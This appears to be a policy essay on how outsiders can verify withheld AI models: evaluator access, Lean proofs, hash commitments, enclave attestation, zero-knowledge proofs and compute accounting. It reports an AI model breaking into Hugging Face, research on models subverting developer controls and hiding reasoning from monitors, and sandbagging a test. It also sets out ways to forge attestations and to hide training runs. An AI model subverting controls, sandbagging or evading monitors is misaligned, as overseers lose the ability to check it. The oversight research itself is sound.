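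A delay can still do harm. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, identifies the models as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched two days before Politico's report. AISI could presumably test the public versions as a customer. It would not get a version without refusals, and it could no longer warn of a problem before release.

AISI would have no public version of a withheld model to test instead. Britain would have to accept the American government's or the developer's account of the model. The American government has its own interests, including good relations with its companies and an advantage in hacking. A second government's tests are valuable because that government has different interests and may use different methods. These tests became more valuable when CAISI stopped publishing.

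British officials played down the effect and said the two governments were working closely together. But AISI has always depended on voluntary cooperation, and a company that wants to stay on good terms with the White House now has a reason to refuse AISI access. Less friendly states have little hope of testing American models if one of America's closest allies cannot count on doing so.

### Evaluators inside the companies

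Even when outsiders can test a finished model on generous terms, the test comes too late to catch some problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model. Apollo proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee.

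In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture (the design of its neural network). Anthropic also works with the biological-risk nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but gives them less access.

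OpenAI followed on 16 November with four evaluators, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR is looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo has six people there for four months. They are examining whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce, a research group, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is analysing them during training. Outsiders are therefore now doing at least some of the white-box work that Charnock and colleagues could not find in January.

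| Evaluator | Limits on its work | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No customer data, privileged information or architecture | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed claims, models and periods | Two reports, with redactions that it can describe |
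| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests | No results about models that are only for internal use |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs and model internals | General findings, though its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

More outside testing may come soon. On 3 December the White House met the six companies that had signed its September accord, including Anthropic and OpenAI. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relays a White House statement that the companies will hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The term "auditor" could cover anything from reading a company's paperwork to what METR does at Anthropic.

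#### Pay

An evaluator whose income comes from the developer may hesitate to publish bad news. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR, as a nonprofit, can probably meet that standard more easily than a consultancy that earns its income by selling services to companies.

Money is only part of the problem, because Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who evaluates them. Even an unpaid evaluator needs the company to grant it access again the next year. Goodfire's role raises a different doubt. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, and in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* he relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

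OpenAI has published rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Anthropic's draft bill would go further. It would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and report certain imminent risks to it within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Evaluators would then have a legal duty to the department, which is independent of the company that gave them access.

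#### Publication

Reuters reported in October that both companies at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic now says it cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can object publicly without revealing what the company removed.

Apollo Research has a similar right at OpenAI to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

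Readers may therefore get a conclusion without the evidence for it, but they will at least know that evidence is missing. They will get less from Transluce, because its terms rule out public results on internal-only models, which the public has no other way to learn about.

#### Scope

The sharpest criticism of OpenAI's programme is about evaluators' access. Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Von Arx says that none of the four projects lets evaluators read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to let them talk to employees. Evaluators at Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with anyone it has not approved in advance. Mowshowitz adds that none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies.

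Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge. They had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI's stated reason for firing them involved sharing information with outsiders. They have a grievance, but they also know from experience how much outside evaluators could see. Other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators, even those the company has approved.

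OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and the company has a process for confirming information they learn informally.

When the scope is narrow, the evaluator also can't check whether the developer has left out any models, because it sees only the ones the developer selects. METR's staff at Anthropic have broader access to internal systems, so they are more likely to find a model that nobody mentioned to them, but this depends on which systems they can search.

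### Security, trade secrets and compromises

The companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues explain that a tester can use token probabilities to work out parts of a model's architecture. Tests of safeguards produce methods for getting around them, which would help attackers if leaked. A dishonest tester could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several developers might also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. METR now has to manage this risk because it works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time away from other work.

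Outside evaluators face a difficulty because a trade secret can also be evidence about risk. When METR extended its judgement of GPT-5 to a later OpenAI model, for instance, it first checked that nothing critical in the architecture had changed. A new architecture might let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that monitors cannot read. METR cannot inspect the architecture of Anthropic's models, so it would have to rely on the company's word or on indirect signs to judge whether the architecture had changed.

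Technical arrangements can narrow the disagreement. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators fine-tune the model or read its activations through a controlled interface. It can give them company laptops, accounts that expire, and secure rooms for reading documents, and it can log which files they open. Companies that accept this give outsiders tools they once reserved for their own researchers. Evaluators agree not to hold the weights themselves, let the company monitor their work, and accept redactions as long as they can say where the gaps are.

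These measures address a developer's concern about leaks, but they do less for a tester who distrusts the developer, because the developer's own servers run the model and return the results. If the developer connected the interface to a weaker model, the tester might not notice. Ruling that out would require independent proof of which weights produced the answers, which secure hardware may eventually provide.

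## Evidence that can be checked without handing over the model

Outsiders can check some of a withheld model's outputs without running the model or trusting its developer's servers. The simplest case is a published result that readers can check directly, such as a mathematical proof. When there is no suitable result to publish, the developer can use cryptography and secure hardware to show that a particular file of weights achieved a particular score, without releasing the file.

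### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. In Lean, the language Epoch AI used for its Erdős benchmark, a small program called the kernel checks each proof. De Moura (2026), the language's chief architect, adds in the talk *Lean* that authors can export their proofs for others to check with separate software.

A proof that passes can still be misleading, because the author may have replaced the famous problem with an easier one or assumed as an axiom something that needed proving. Lean users mention both tricks in the Lean Zulip chat archive, a record of their discussion forum.

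The hardest test of this machinery came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician mentioned earlier, released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis says where the zeros of a certain function lie, and so how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and no human yet fully understands it. A day later the communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified it as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

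1. The hypothesis was already in Mathlib as a formal statement, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and got the same exported file.
3. Two independent tools compared the theorem in his code with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
4. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, provided that set theory is sound.

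Checking the proof took far less effort than finding it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one checker went through the entire export in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another in 28 minutes on 80. The code relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* points out that for the theorem to be false now, all of these programs would need to have unnoticed bugs at the same time. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to pay. Its president said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

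None of these checks identifies the model. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted at the time that Alpöge's announcement did not say which version of Claude he had used. Mills later attributed the proof to an unreleased "research" version. The theorem is about as certain as anything in mathematics, but its connection to a withheld model depends on press reports and an Anthropic employee's word.

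OpenAI's evidence is broader and less thoroughly checked. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. One manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. Another claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis and which some mathematicians call a quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

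Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean versions soon after the release. Human readers need to check the rest. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one proof contained a sign error, and it revised fourteen others. The independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings. By 19 October human experts had worked through a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) says set it apart from other recent AI proofs.

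Even if many of the unchecked manuscripts turn out to be wrong, the formalised ones are strong evidence that OpenAI has a model with remarkable mathematical ability. The alternative is that OpenAI secretly had people solve a large number of open problems across most of mathematics, which is hard to believe. This argument depends on the number of problems solved, so it doesn't apply to a single proof by a skilled mathematician working with a model.

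### What a finished proof leaves out

Outsiders cannot see the failures, cost or human help behind a proof, or how the developer chose the problems, unless the developer discloses this information.

OpenAI disclosed part of this. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average published result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service. If each of the 372 families answers one problem, the model produced a publishable result on about one problem in eleven. The true success rate could be higher, because OpenAI published only results it judged significant, and it could be lower on problems somebody else picked.

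OpenAI's average of three hours covers only the successes, so the total time per result also depends on how long the model spent on the failures. If it spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each published family.

Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the panel had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computation behind such results. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave estimates of the computation but did not disclose the prompts or the model's name. OpenAI did say that most results came from one fixed procedure. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists two exceptions, a case of the Hodge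 conjecture and the result on the zeta function, both among the most impressive in the collection. A person also edited the zeta manuscript to make it easier to read.

Companies occasionally report a failure. In August 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had found a new result about the same function by accident, after being asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis and failing. Three months later Claude settled it with help from Alpöge. Without the August report, outsiders would know only about the success.

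It is hard to say how much Alpöge's help mattered. By his own account, he started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. He replaced its calculus technique, which doesn't work for whole numbers, with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* adds that Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits he is not an expert in those parts of the argument. In a New York Times article quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Antena 3's *Un matematician spune că a rezolvat cu AI unul dintre marile mistere*, citing The Washington Post, says it was also unclear how much computing power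 the work took. So a rival can't tell from the proof what Claude could do for an ordinary mathematician or on its own.

The proof is also weaker evidence of superhuman ability than it seems. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released a 900-page draft of a different proof that he had worked on for almost twelve years without AI. The draft is incomplete and mathematicians are still reading it, but his former thesis adviser said it was credible and had no major gaps. If his proof is correct, one person could do what Claude and Alpöge did, though far more slowly.

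Finally, a proof is evidence of a model's mathematical ability. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the intelligence needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis doesn't generalise far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. A proof therefore doesn't show that the model can, for example, run a laboratory.

### The disputed enzyme

The problem of human help is worse outside mathematics. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) reported that Claude had made a biological discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial system that biologists have adapted to edit genes.

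Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 agents (copies of the model that plan and carry out tasks) picked out 3,500 candidates, of which 20 made the final list. One agent then found a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Anthropic doesn't yet know what the system does, and the work has not been peer reviewed.

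Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who had just finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had found the same sequences in 2022. The team had not published them but had used Claude extensively. He told elDiarioAR that Claude had access to his thesis manuscript, the laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators (*Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*). He suspects that Anthropic used his data or, more probably in his view, that its scientists already knew of the sequences and steered the model towards them. He says he has no proof that Claude took the finding from his files. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), which reprints a New York Times article, includes Anthropic's denial.

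The sequences occur in nature, so a capable model could have found them without Mestre's drafts, and separate teams often make the same discovery. But the published finding would look the same if the model had learned of it from Mestre's files, or if a scientist had guided it toward the sequences. These possibilities imply very different abilities. To tell which happened, an outsider would need the full prompts, the agents' logs and a record of what the model had trained on, and only Anthropic has those.

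Mestre has to show that his draft dates from 2022. He could have made this easy by publishing a hash of the draft that year, without publishing the draft itself.

### Hash commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a file from its hash or to find two files with the same hash. The best general method for finding such a pair takes about 2^128 attempts, far more than all the world's computers could make.

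People use hashes to commit to a file now and reveal it later:

1. The author writes the file m and picks a long random number r.
2. The author computes h = H(r, m), the hash of the number and the file together.
3. The author publishes h somewhere that gives it a reliable date, such as a newspaper.
4. Later the author reveals r and m.
5. Anyone can compute the hash again. If it equals h, the author had that exact file on the earlier date.

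The random number r stops a rival from guessing the committed value. If a developer hashed only a test score, a whole number from 0 to 100, a rival could hash all 101 possible scores and see which hash matches. If the developer hashes the score together with an r of 256 random bits, the rival would have to guess those bits as well.

Anthropic used this method for Mythos Preview. When it announced the model in April 2026, it could not describe most of the software flaws the model had found, since attackers would have exploited them before developers could issue fixes. For many of these flaws, it published a hash of the details and promised to reveal the details once a fix was available. Readers can then confirm that Anthropic had a description of the flaw in April, and they can test the flaw on an old copy of the software. They still have to trust Anthropic's claim that the model found the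 flaw without an engineer's help.

A commitment also doesn't stop an author from revealing only what turned out well. Ten yes-or-no forecasts have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, so someone who publishes a hash of every combination can later open the correct one and appear to have predicted all ten outcomes. To prevent this, readers need to know how many commitments the author has made, and the author has to open all of them or explain why some remain unopened.

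A developer can commit to a file of weights in the same way. Hashing a terabyte of weights takes about 17 minutes at a gigabyte a second. A tester who later sees the same hash knows that the weights have not changed. But two different hashes don't show that a developer has two importantly different models. Any further training produces a new hash, but so does rounding the weights to save memory, which may barely affect what the model can do.

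Sutherland published the hash of the exported Riemann proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes. Mathematicians checking the proof relied on the hash to confirm that their separate copies were identical.

Examiners can commit to test questions too. If the examiner publishes a hash of the questions and the developer publishes a hash of the weights before either reveals anything, the developer can't train the model on the questions and the examiner can't pick questions to suit the model. An examiner with many questions can build a Merkle tree by hashing each question, then hashing the hashes in pairs until only one remains. To show later that one question was among 1,000, the examiner reveals only that question and about ten hashes, and the other 999 stay secret.

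The hashes only fix the inputs, so someone still has to show that running these weights on these questions gave the stated score.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory, called an enclave or trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts that memory, so even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. When the program starts, the processor hashes it and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip, producing a signed report called an attestation. Anyone with the manufacturer's public key can use the attestation to check that a genuine chip is running that exact program.

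*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applied this to tests of AI models. The developer supplies the model's weights and the auditor supplies the test questions, each encrypted so that only the enclave can decrypt them. Both sides can read the test program beforehand. The program runs the model on the questions and computes the score, and the chip signs a report that ties the score to hashes of the weights, the questions and the program. The auditor receives the score and the report but not the weights, and the developer never sees the questions. A customer can later use the hash of the weights to confirm that a service runs the audited model.

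The prototype ran a small version of Llama 3.1, a model with public weights, on ordinary processors, which are slow at this work. Newer AI chips can do it much faster. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that confidential computing slowed typical requests to language models by less than 7%, and almost not at all for larger models and longer texts, so the slowdown is too small to be an obstacle.

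*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists secure enclaves among the safeguards for outside testing. Testers who use a model through its developer's interface could use attestation to confirm which weights they were testing.

The main weakness is that the verifier has to trust the chip. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's secure processors and forge attestations, and showed that this also undermines Nvidia's protections. The attack needs physical access to the machine, which may be in the building of the company whose claim is being checked. The risk may therefore be greater here than in cloud computing, where companies often treat physical attacks as unlikely because their customers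 are far away.

Two rivals could choose the machine at random from a shop's stock and keep it in a room they guard together. They would still have to trust the manufacturer. An American company might accept a report signed by an American chip, but a Chinese company would worry that the US government could force the manufacturer to sign a false report. The reverse would hold for a Chinese chip. The rivals could run the test on both chips and accept the score only if the reports agree, but each side would then have to expose its secrets to the other's hardware.

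### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here, the developer would prove that it has weights matching a published hash and that running them on a given set of questions produces a given score. The verifier gets a short file and checks it on its own computer, so nobody has to trust a chip.

To see how a verifier can check a huge computation cheaply, take the multiplication of large tables of numbers (matrices), which is most of what a language model does. Suppose a developer claims that AB = C, where each matrix has n rows and n columns. Doing the multiplication again takes about n³ steps. Instead, the verifier can pick a random column of numbers, v, and check whether

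A(Bv) = Cv.

That takes about 3n² multiplications, so for n = 10,000 it takes 300 million instead of a trillion. If C is wrong anywhere, a random v will almost certainly reveal the error. Proof systems do their arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime p, which makes the chance of missing an error at most 1/p.

In this simple version, the verifier sees the matrices. In a zero-knowledge system, the developer instead commits to them and answers random checks on the committed numbers, adding randomness to hide them. Other parts of the model, such as the step that turns raw outputs into probabilities, need separate methods. The system works with whole numbers, while models normally use decimals, so the proof covers a slightly rounded copy of the model.

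*Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to test scores. The weights are private, the test questions are public, and the verifier receives the score, a hash of the model and a proof that the model with that hash earned the score. A customer can later demand a proof that an answer came from the same model. The method works in principle for any standard neural network, but the models in the demonstration were tiny compared with frontier models.

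The obstacle is the amount of computation a proof requires. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, reported producing a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Running such a model once over a short text takes about a second or less on a modern chip, so the proof took something like a thousand times as long. If proving time grows in proportion to model size, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 19 hours for each short text, or 9,600 hours for a test of 500 questions. A large developer has enough chips to do that in a day. But a reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers, which multiplies the proving time again, and a proof for a task that takes the model hours of work with tools would be far from feasible. No developer appears to have published such a proof for a frontier model's score.

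Sampling could reduce the number of proofs needed. The developer first commits to all 500 answers, and the verifier then picks 50 at random and asks for proofs of only those. To raise its score by ten percentage points, the developer would have to fake at least 50 of the 500 answers. The chance that none of the fakes is in the sample is about 0.9^50, or 0.5%.

Verifiers have to trust the mathematics behind the proof system and the software that implements it. Some systems also need a one-off setup in which the participants generate secret numbers and destroy them, because anyone who kept all the secrets could forge proofs.

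### Comparing warheads without seeing them

Arms inspectors have a similar problem. A country that promises to dismantle a nuclear warhead wants to prove that the object it presents is a warhead without revealing the design. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed a solution in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*.

The method compares the object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A neutron beam passes through the object to a grid of detectors that count the neutrons. Thick or dense parts let fewer through, so the counts would normally form a picture of the design. To prevent that, the host secretly preloads each detector with the counts needed to bring all the detectors to the same total.

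Suppose the agreed total is 1,000. A detector behind a dense part of a real warhead would count 300 neutrons, so the host preloads it with 700. Another detector behind a lighter part would count 800, so the host preloads it with 200. If the object is real, both totals end near 1,000, and the inspector sees a flat grid with random noise. A hoax that lets 450 neutrons through the dense part would produce a total of 1,150. The noise in a count of 1,000 is about 32 (the square root of 1,000), so an excess of 150 is easy to detect. The preloaded counts also need random noise of the right size, or the noise in the totals would reveal part of the warhead's image.

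A dishonest host could load the detectors to match the hoax. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors that are supposed to be identical, and the inspector chooses at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the other object. A host who adjusted one set for the hoax has an even chance of being caught each round, and so a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting through ten rounds undetected.

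The 2014 paper tested the idea in computer simulations. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) then tried the comparison on real patterns of aluminium and steel cubes and could tell when two patterns differed.

In this protocol, as in a test of committed weights, the inspector learns whether the object matches the reference but not what is inside it. Both also need a trustworthy reference. If the reference warhead is a fake, a match would only show that the other object is the same fake, so inspectors might want to pick the reference themselves from a deployed missile. The equivalent for AI is to take the hash from the machines that do the developer's everyday work instead of from a file the developer prepared for the test.

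The largest difference from warhead verification is that a check on a model has to establish how capable it is. Inspectors can verify a warhead by comparing its structure with that of a known one, but nobody can tell how capable a model is by comparing its weights with another model's. A verifier has to run the model, and the result depends on which questions it gets and how well it is prompted.

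### Two rivals confirm one score

Suppose developer A tells its rival B that a withheld model scores 72% on hard programming problems, and B wants to confirm the score. A won't hand over the weights, and B won't hand over its questions because it wants to reuse some of them. They agree to use an attested machine in a jointly guarded room.

1. They write a test program that gives the model each question, allows a fixed number of tokens and a single attempt, and marks the answers automatically. Both inspect it and record its hash.
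2. A picks a random number and publishes a hash of that number and the weights.
3. B writes 500 new questions with an answer key, picks a random number of its own and publishes a hash of everything.
4. Each side also commits to a random seed. Models choose their words partly at random, and combining the two seeds means that neither side can pick a lucky run.
5. The machine starts the program and issues its attestation. Both check the manufacturer's signature and confirm that the program's hash is the agreed one.
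6. A sends the weights and B sends the questions, each encrypted so that only the enclave can open them. Each also sends its seed and random number.
7. The program recomputes all the hashes and stops if any of them differs from the published one. Otherwise it runs the test.
8. The machine signs one report that contains the hashes, the seeds, a serial number that B chose for this run, and the score. It then erases the weights and the questions.

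If the model gets 360 of 500 questions right, the reported score is 72%. The standard error is √(0.72 × 0.28 / 500), or two percentage points, so B can estimate that the model's success rate on questions of this kind is between about 68% and 76%. B's serial number stops A from running the test many times in secret and presenting the best result.

A reveals very little about the weights, at most nine bits, because there are only 501 possible scores. But A has to read the test program carefully, because a program could be written to hide part of the weights in the score. A should also limit how often B may repeat the test, since many scores on cleverly chosen questions would together reveal detailed information about the weights.

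With a zero-knowledge proof, A could do the same on its own computers without anyone having to trust a chip. A would have to see B's questions, which would make them useless for later tests, but it could not change the weights to suit them because it would already have committed to the weights. Log-perplexity would be easier to prove than a programming test result, because measuring it takes one pass over a fixed text and doesn't require the model to generate long answers.

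If the hardware and the cryptography hold, the report proves that:

- A had weights with the published hash before it could see the questions
- those weights, under the agreed program, got this score on B's questions
- neither side changed its file between the commitment and the test.

It doesn't prove that:

- the model could do no better, since A may have trained it to hold back or agreed to a program that suits it badly
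- the score says anything about tasks unlike B's questions
- A trained the model itself, rather than copying or stealing it
- A uses this model in its everyday work
- A has no stronger one.

The first gap matters little if A is trying to impress B, because A then has every reason to prepare the model well. A high score is enough to show the capability, since A could not have raised it by cheating unless the hardware or the program had a flaw. But if the two have agreed to stay below a limit, A may want a low score, and the protocol will certify one even if A made the model perform badly on purpose. B could ask to write its own prompts or to fine-tune the model inside the enclave before the test, but neither would help B find a stronger model that A keeps elsewhere.

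## Finding models that nobody has declared

In the protocol above, developer A could prove the score of one model while keeping a stronger one on other machines. To rule that out, B would have to know what all of A's chips had been doing, or find some other sign of the undeclared model.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that a developer can train an undeclared model alongside declared work in a data centre that inspectors know about, or in one they don't know about. A developer that cheats will pick whichever one inspectors watch less closely, so strict checks on known data centres achieve little if it can easily hide another.

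### What a secret model leaves behind

Suppose a developer wants a hidden site with 10,000 chips. The chips would cost $300 million at $30,000 each, a price that Baker and colleagues cite for Nvidia's H100. The site would draw about 14 megawatts if each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. Somebody has to sell the chips, build the site and connect the power, and these transactions appear in sales records, company accounts and electricity bills. Satellites may photograph the construction, and infrared images may show the heat.

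A determined state can get round all of this by putting the chips underground or inside an ordinary factory, forging invoices, or spreading the training over many small sites. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images and financial audits only as supplements to stronger checks. But a state needs other people's help to hide a site. Few companies have experience of building data centres underwater, for example, and if a state hired one, people at that company would know about the site.

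These traces are little help if the developer trains the secret model in a known data centre, because the chips and the power already have an innocent explanation. Inspectors then need evidence of how the developer uses the chips. The pattern of power use over time can help distinguish training from answering customers' requests. So can network traffic, because chips training one large model constantly exchange data with each other but send little to the outside world. Inspectors can also look for staff whose assignments don't match any declared project. Baker and colleagues also suggest asking whether the declared work makes sense for the company. For example, inspectors should be suspicious if an AI developer claimed to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations.

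Using a secret model may also reveal that it exists. The public learned of OpenAI's internal-only research model because the model broke into Hugging Face, and proofs of famous conjectures pointed to unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. In those cases, though, the company lost control of the model or wanted credit for its results. A state that used a secret model for hacking would try to make the attacks look like the work of people or of a public model. A model that is stored but not used produces no evidence of this kind.

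### Keeping accounts of computation

Compute accounting means checking whether a developer's declared work explains everything its chips did. Baker and colleagues prefer tracking chips to tracking electricity or algorithms because advanced AI chips have few uses outside AI and fill large buildings. Electricity has many other uses, and a new algorithm is small enough to store on a memory stick.

The approach goes back to Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which proposes a system for detecting large training runs. It works roughly as follows:

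1. Governments register advanced chips at the few factories that make them and keep track of who owns each one.
2. At random moments, each chip saves a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory and stores a hash of the snapshot where the owner can't alter it.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and the weights at intermediate stages.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random from the register. They check the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
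5. The developer has to match each hash to a transcript, and the inspectors re-run parts of the transcript to see whether it really leads to those weights.

The developer can't choose which moments the chips record, so a secret run leaves hashes that don't match any declared run. In an ordinary test, the developer decides which models to show.

Inspectors can catch a large run by checking a small number of chips. Suppose a secret run uses 10,000 of a company's 100,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, nearly all of the 10,000 will hold evidence of the run. The chance that 44 randomly chosen chips include none of the 10,000 is 0.9^44, or about 1%. Giving the secret run a tenth of every chip's time instead wouldn't hide it, because about 59% of all the company's chips would then hold at least one snapshot of the run.

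Shavit calculates that, for an owner of 100,000 H100 chips, inspecting 60 chips a year gives a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 1.3 × 10^26 operations. Catching a run of about 10^25 operations requires 771 inspections a year. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors would be enough to catch runs of that smaller size anywhere in a world with ten million faster chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

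These figures assume that the chips record their work faithfully. Chips sold before the scheme starts may lack the necessary security features, and governments may not be able to find them all, so runs small enough to fit on those chips would escape detection. Scientists use the same chips for work such as climate modelling. Shavit had no reliable way to distinguish that work from AI training and would leave some chips unmonitored until someone finds a way to do so. Re-running a transcript doesn't reproduce the weights exactly, which may allow forgeries.

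Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current chips would withstand a hostile state. They suggest adding separate devices that record the data passing between chips or measure their power use, but they warn that many of the technologies they discuss have yet to be built or tested under attack. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) considers how states could verify several possible agreements. It makes pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics, according to a summary by IAPS, a research institute whose staff contributed to the report. Such pessimism seems right for completeness checks, because they matter most when a developer is trying to defeat them.

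A simpler record would list only each job's name, type and size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that such a list gives no strong guarantee, because a developer could make one training run look like several. A run of 3 × 10^25 operations might appear as thirty experiments of 10^24 each. Full transcripts are harder to fake, but they contain the developer's most valuable secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make rules on AI credible without forcing companies or states to expose such secrets. Completeness checks need those tools even more than tests of a single model do, because they cover all of a developer's research, including projects its rivals don't know about.

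### How accurate the accounts must be

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, and on average gets 40% of that speed out of them. Over 90 days, they perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations.

If the company can explain nine-tenths of this computation, 3.1 × 10^25 operations remain unexplained. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, so the unexplained part is enough to train a model of that size. To rule out such a model, inspectors would have to account for all but about 6% of the computation, or all but 0.6% with a million chips.

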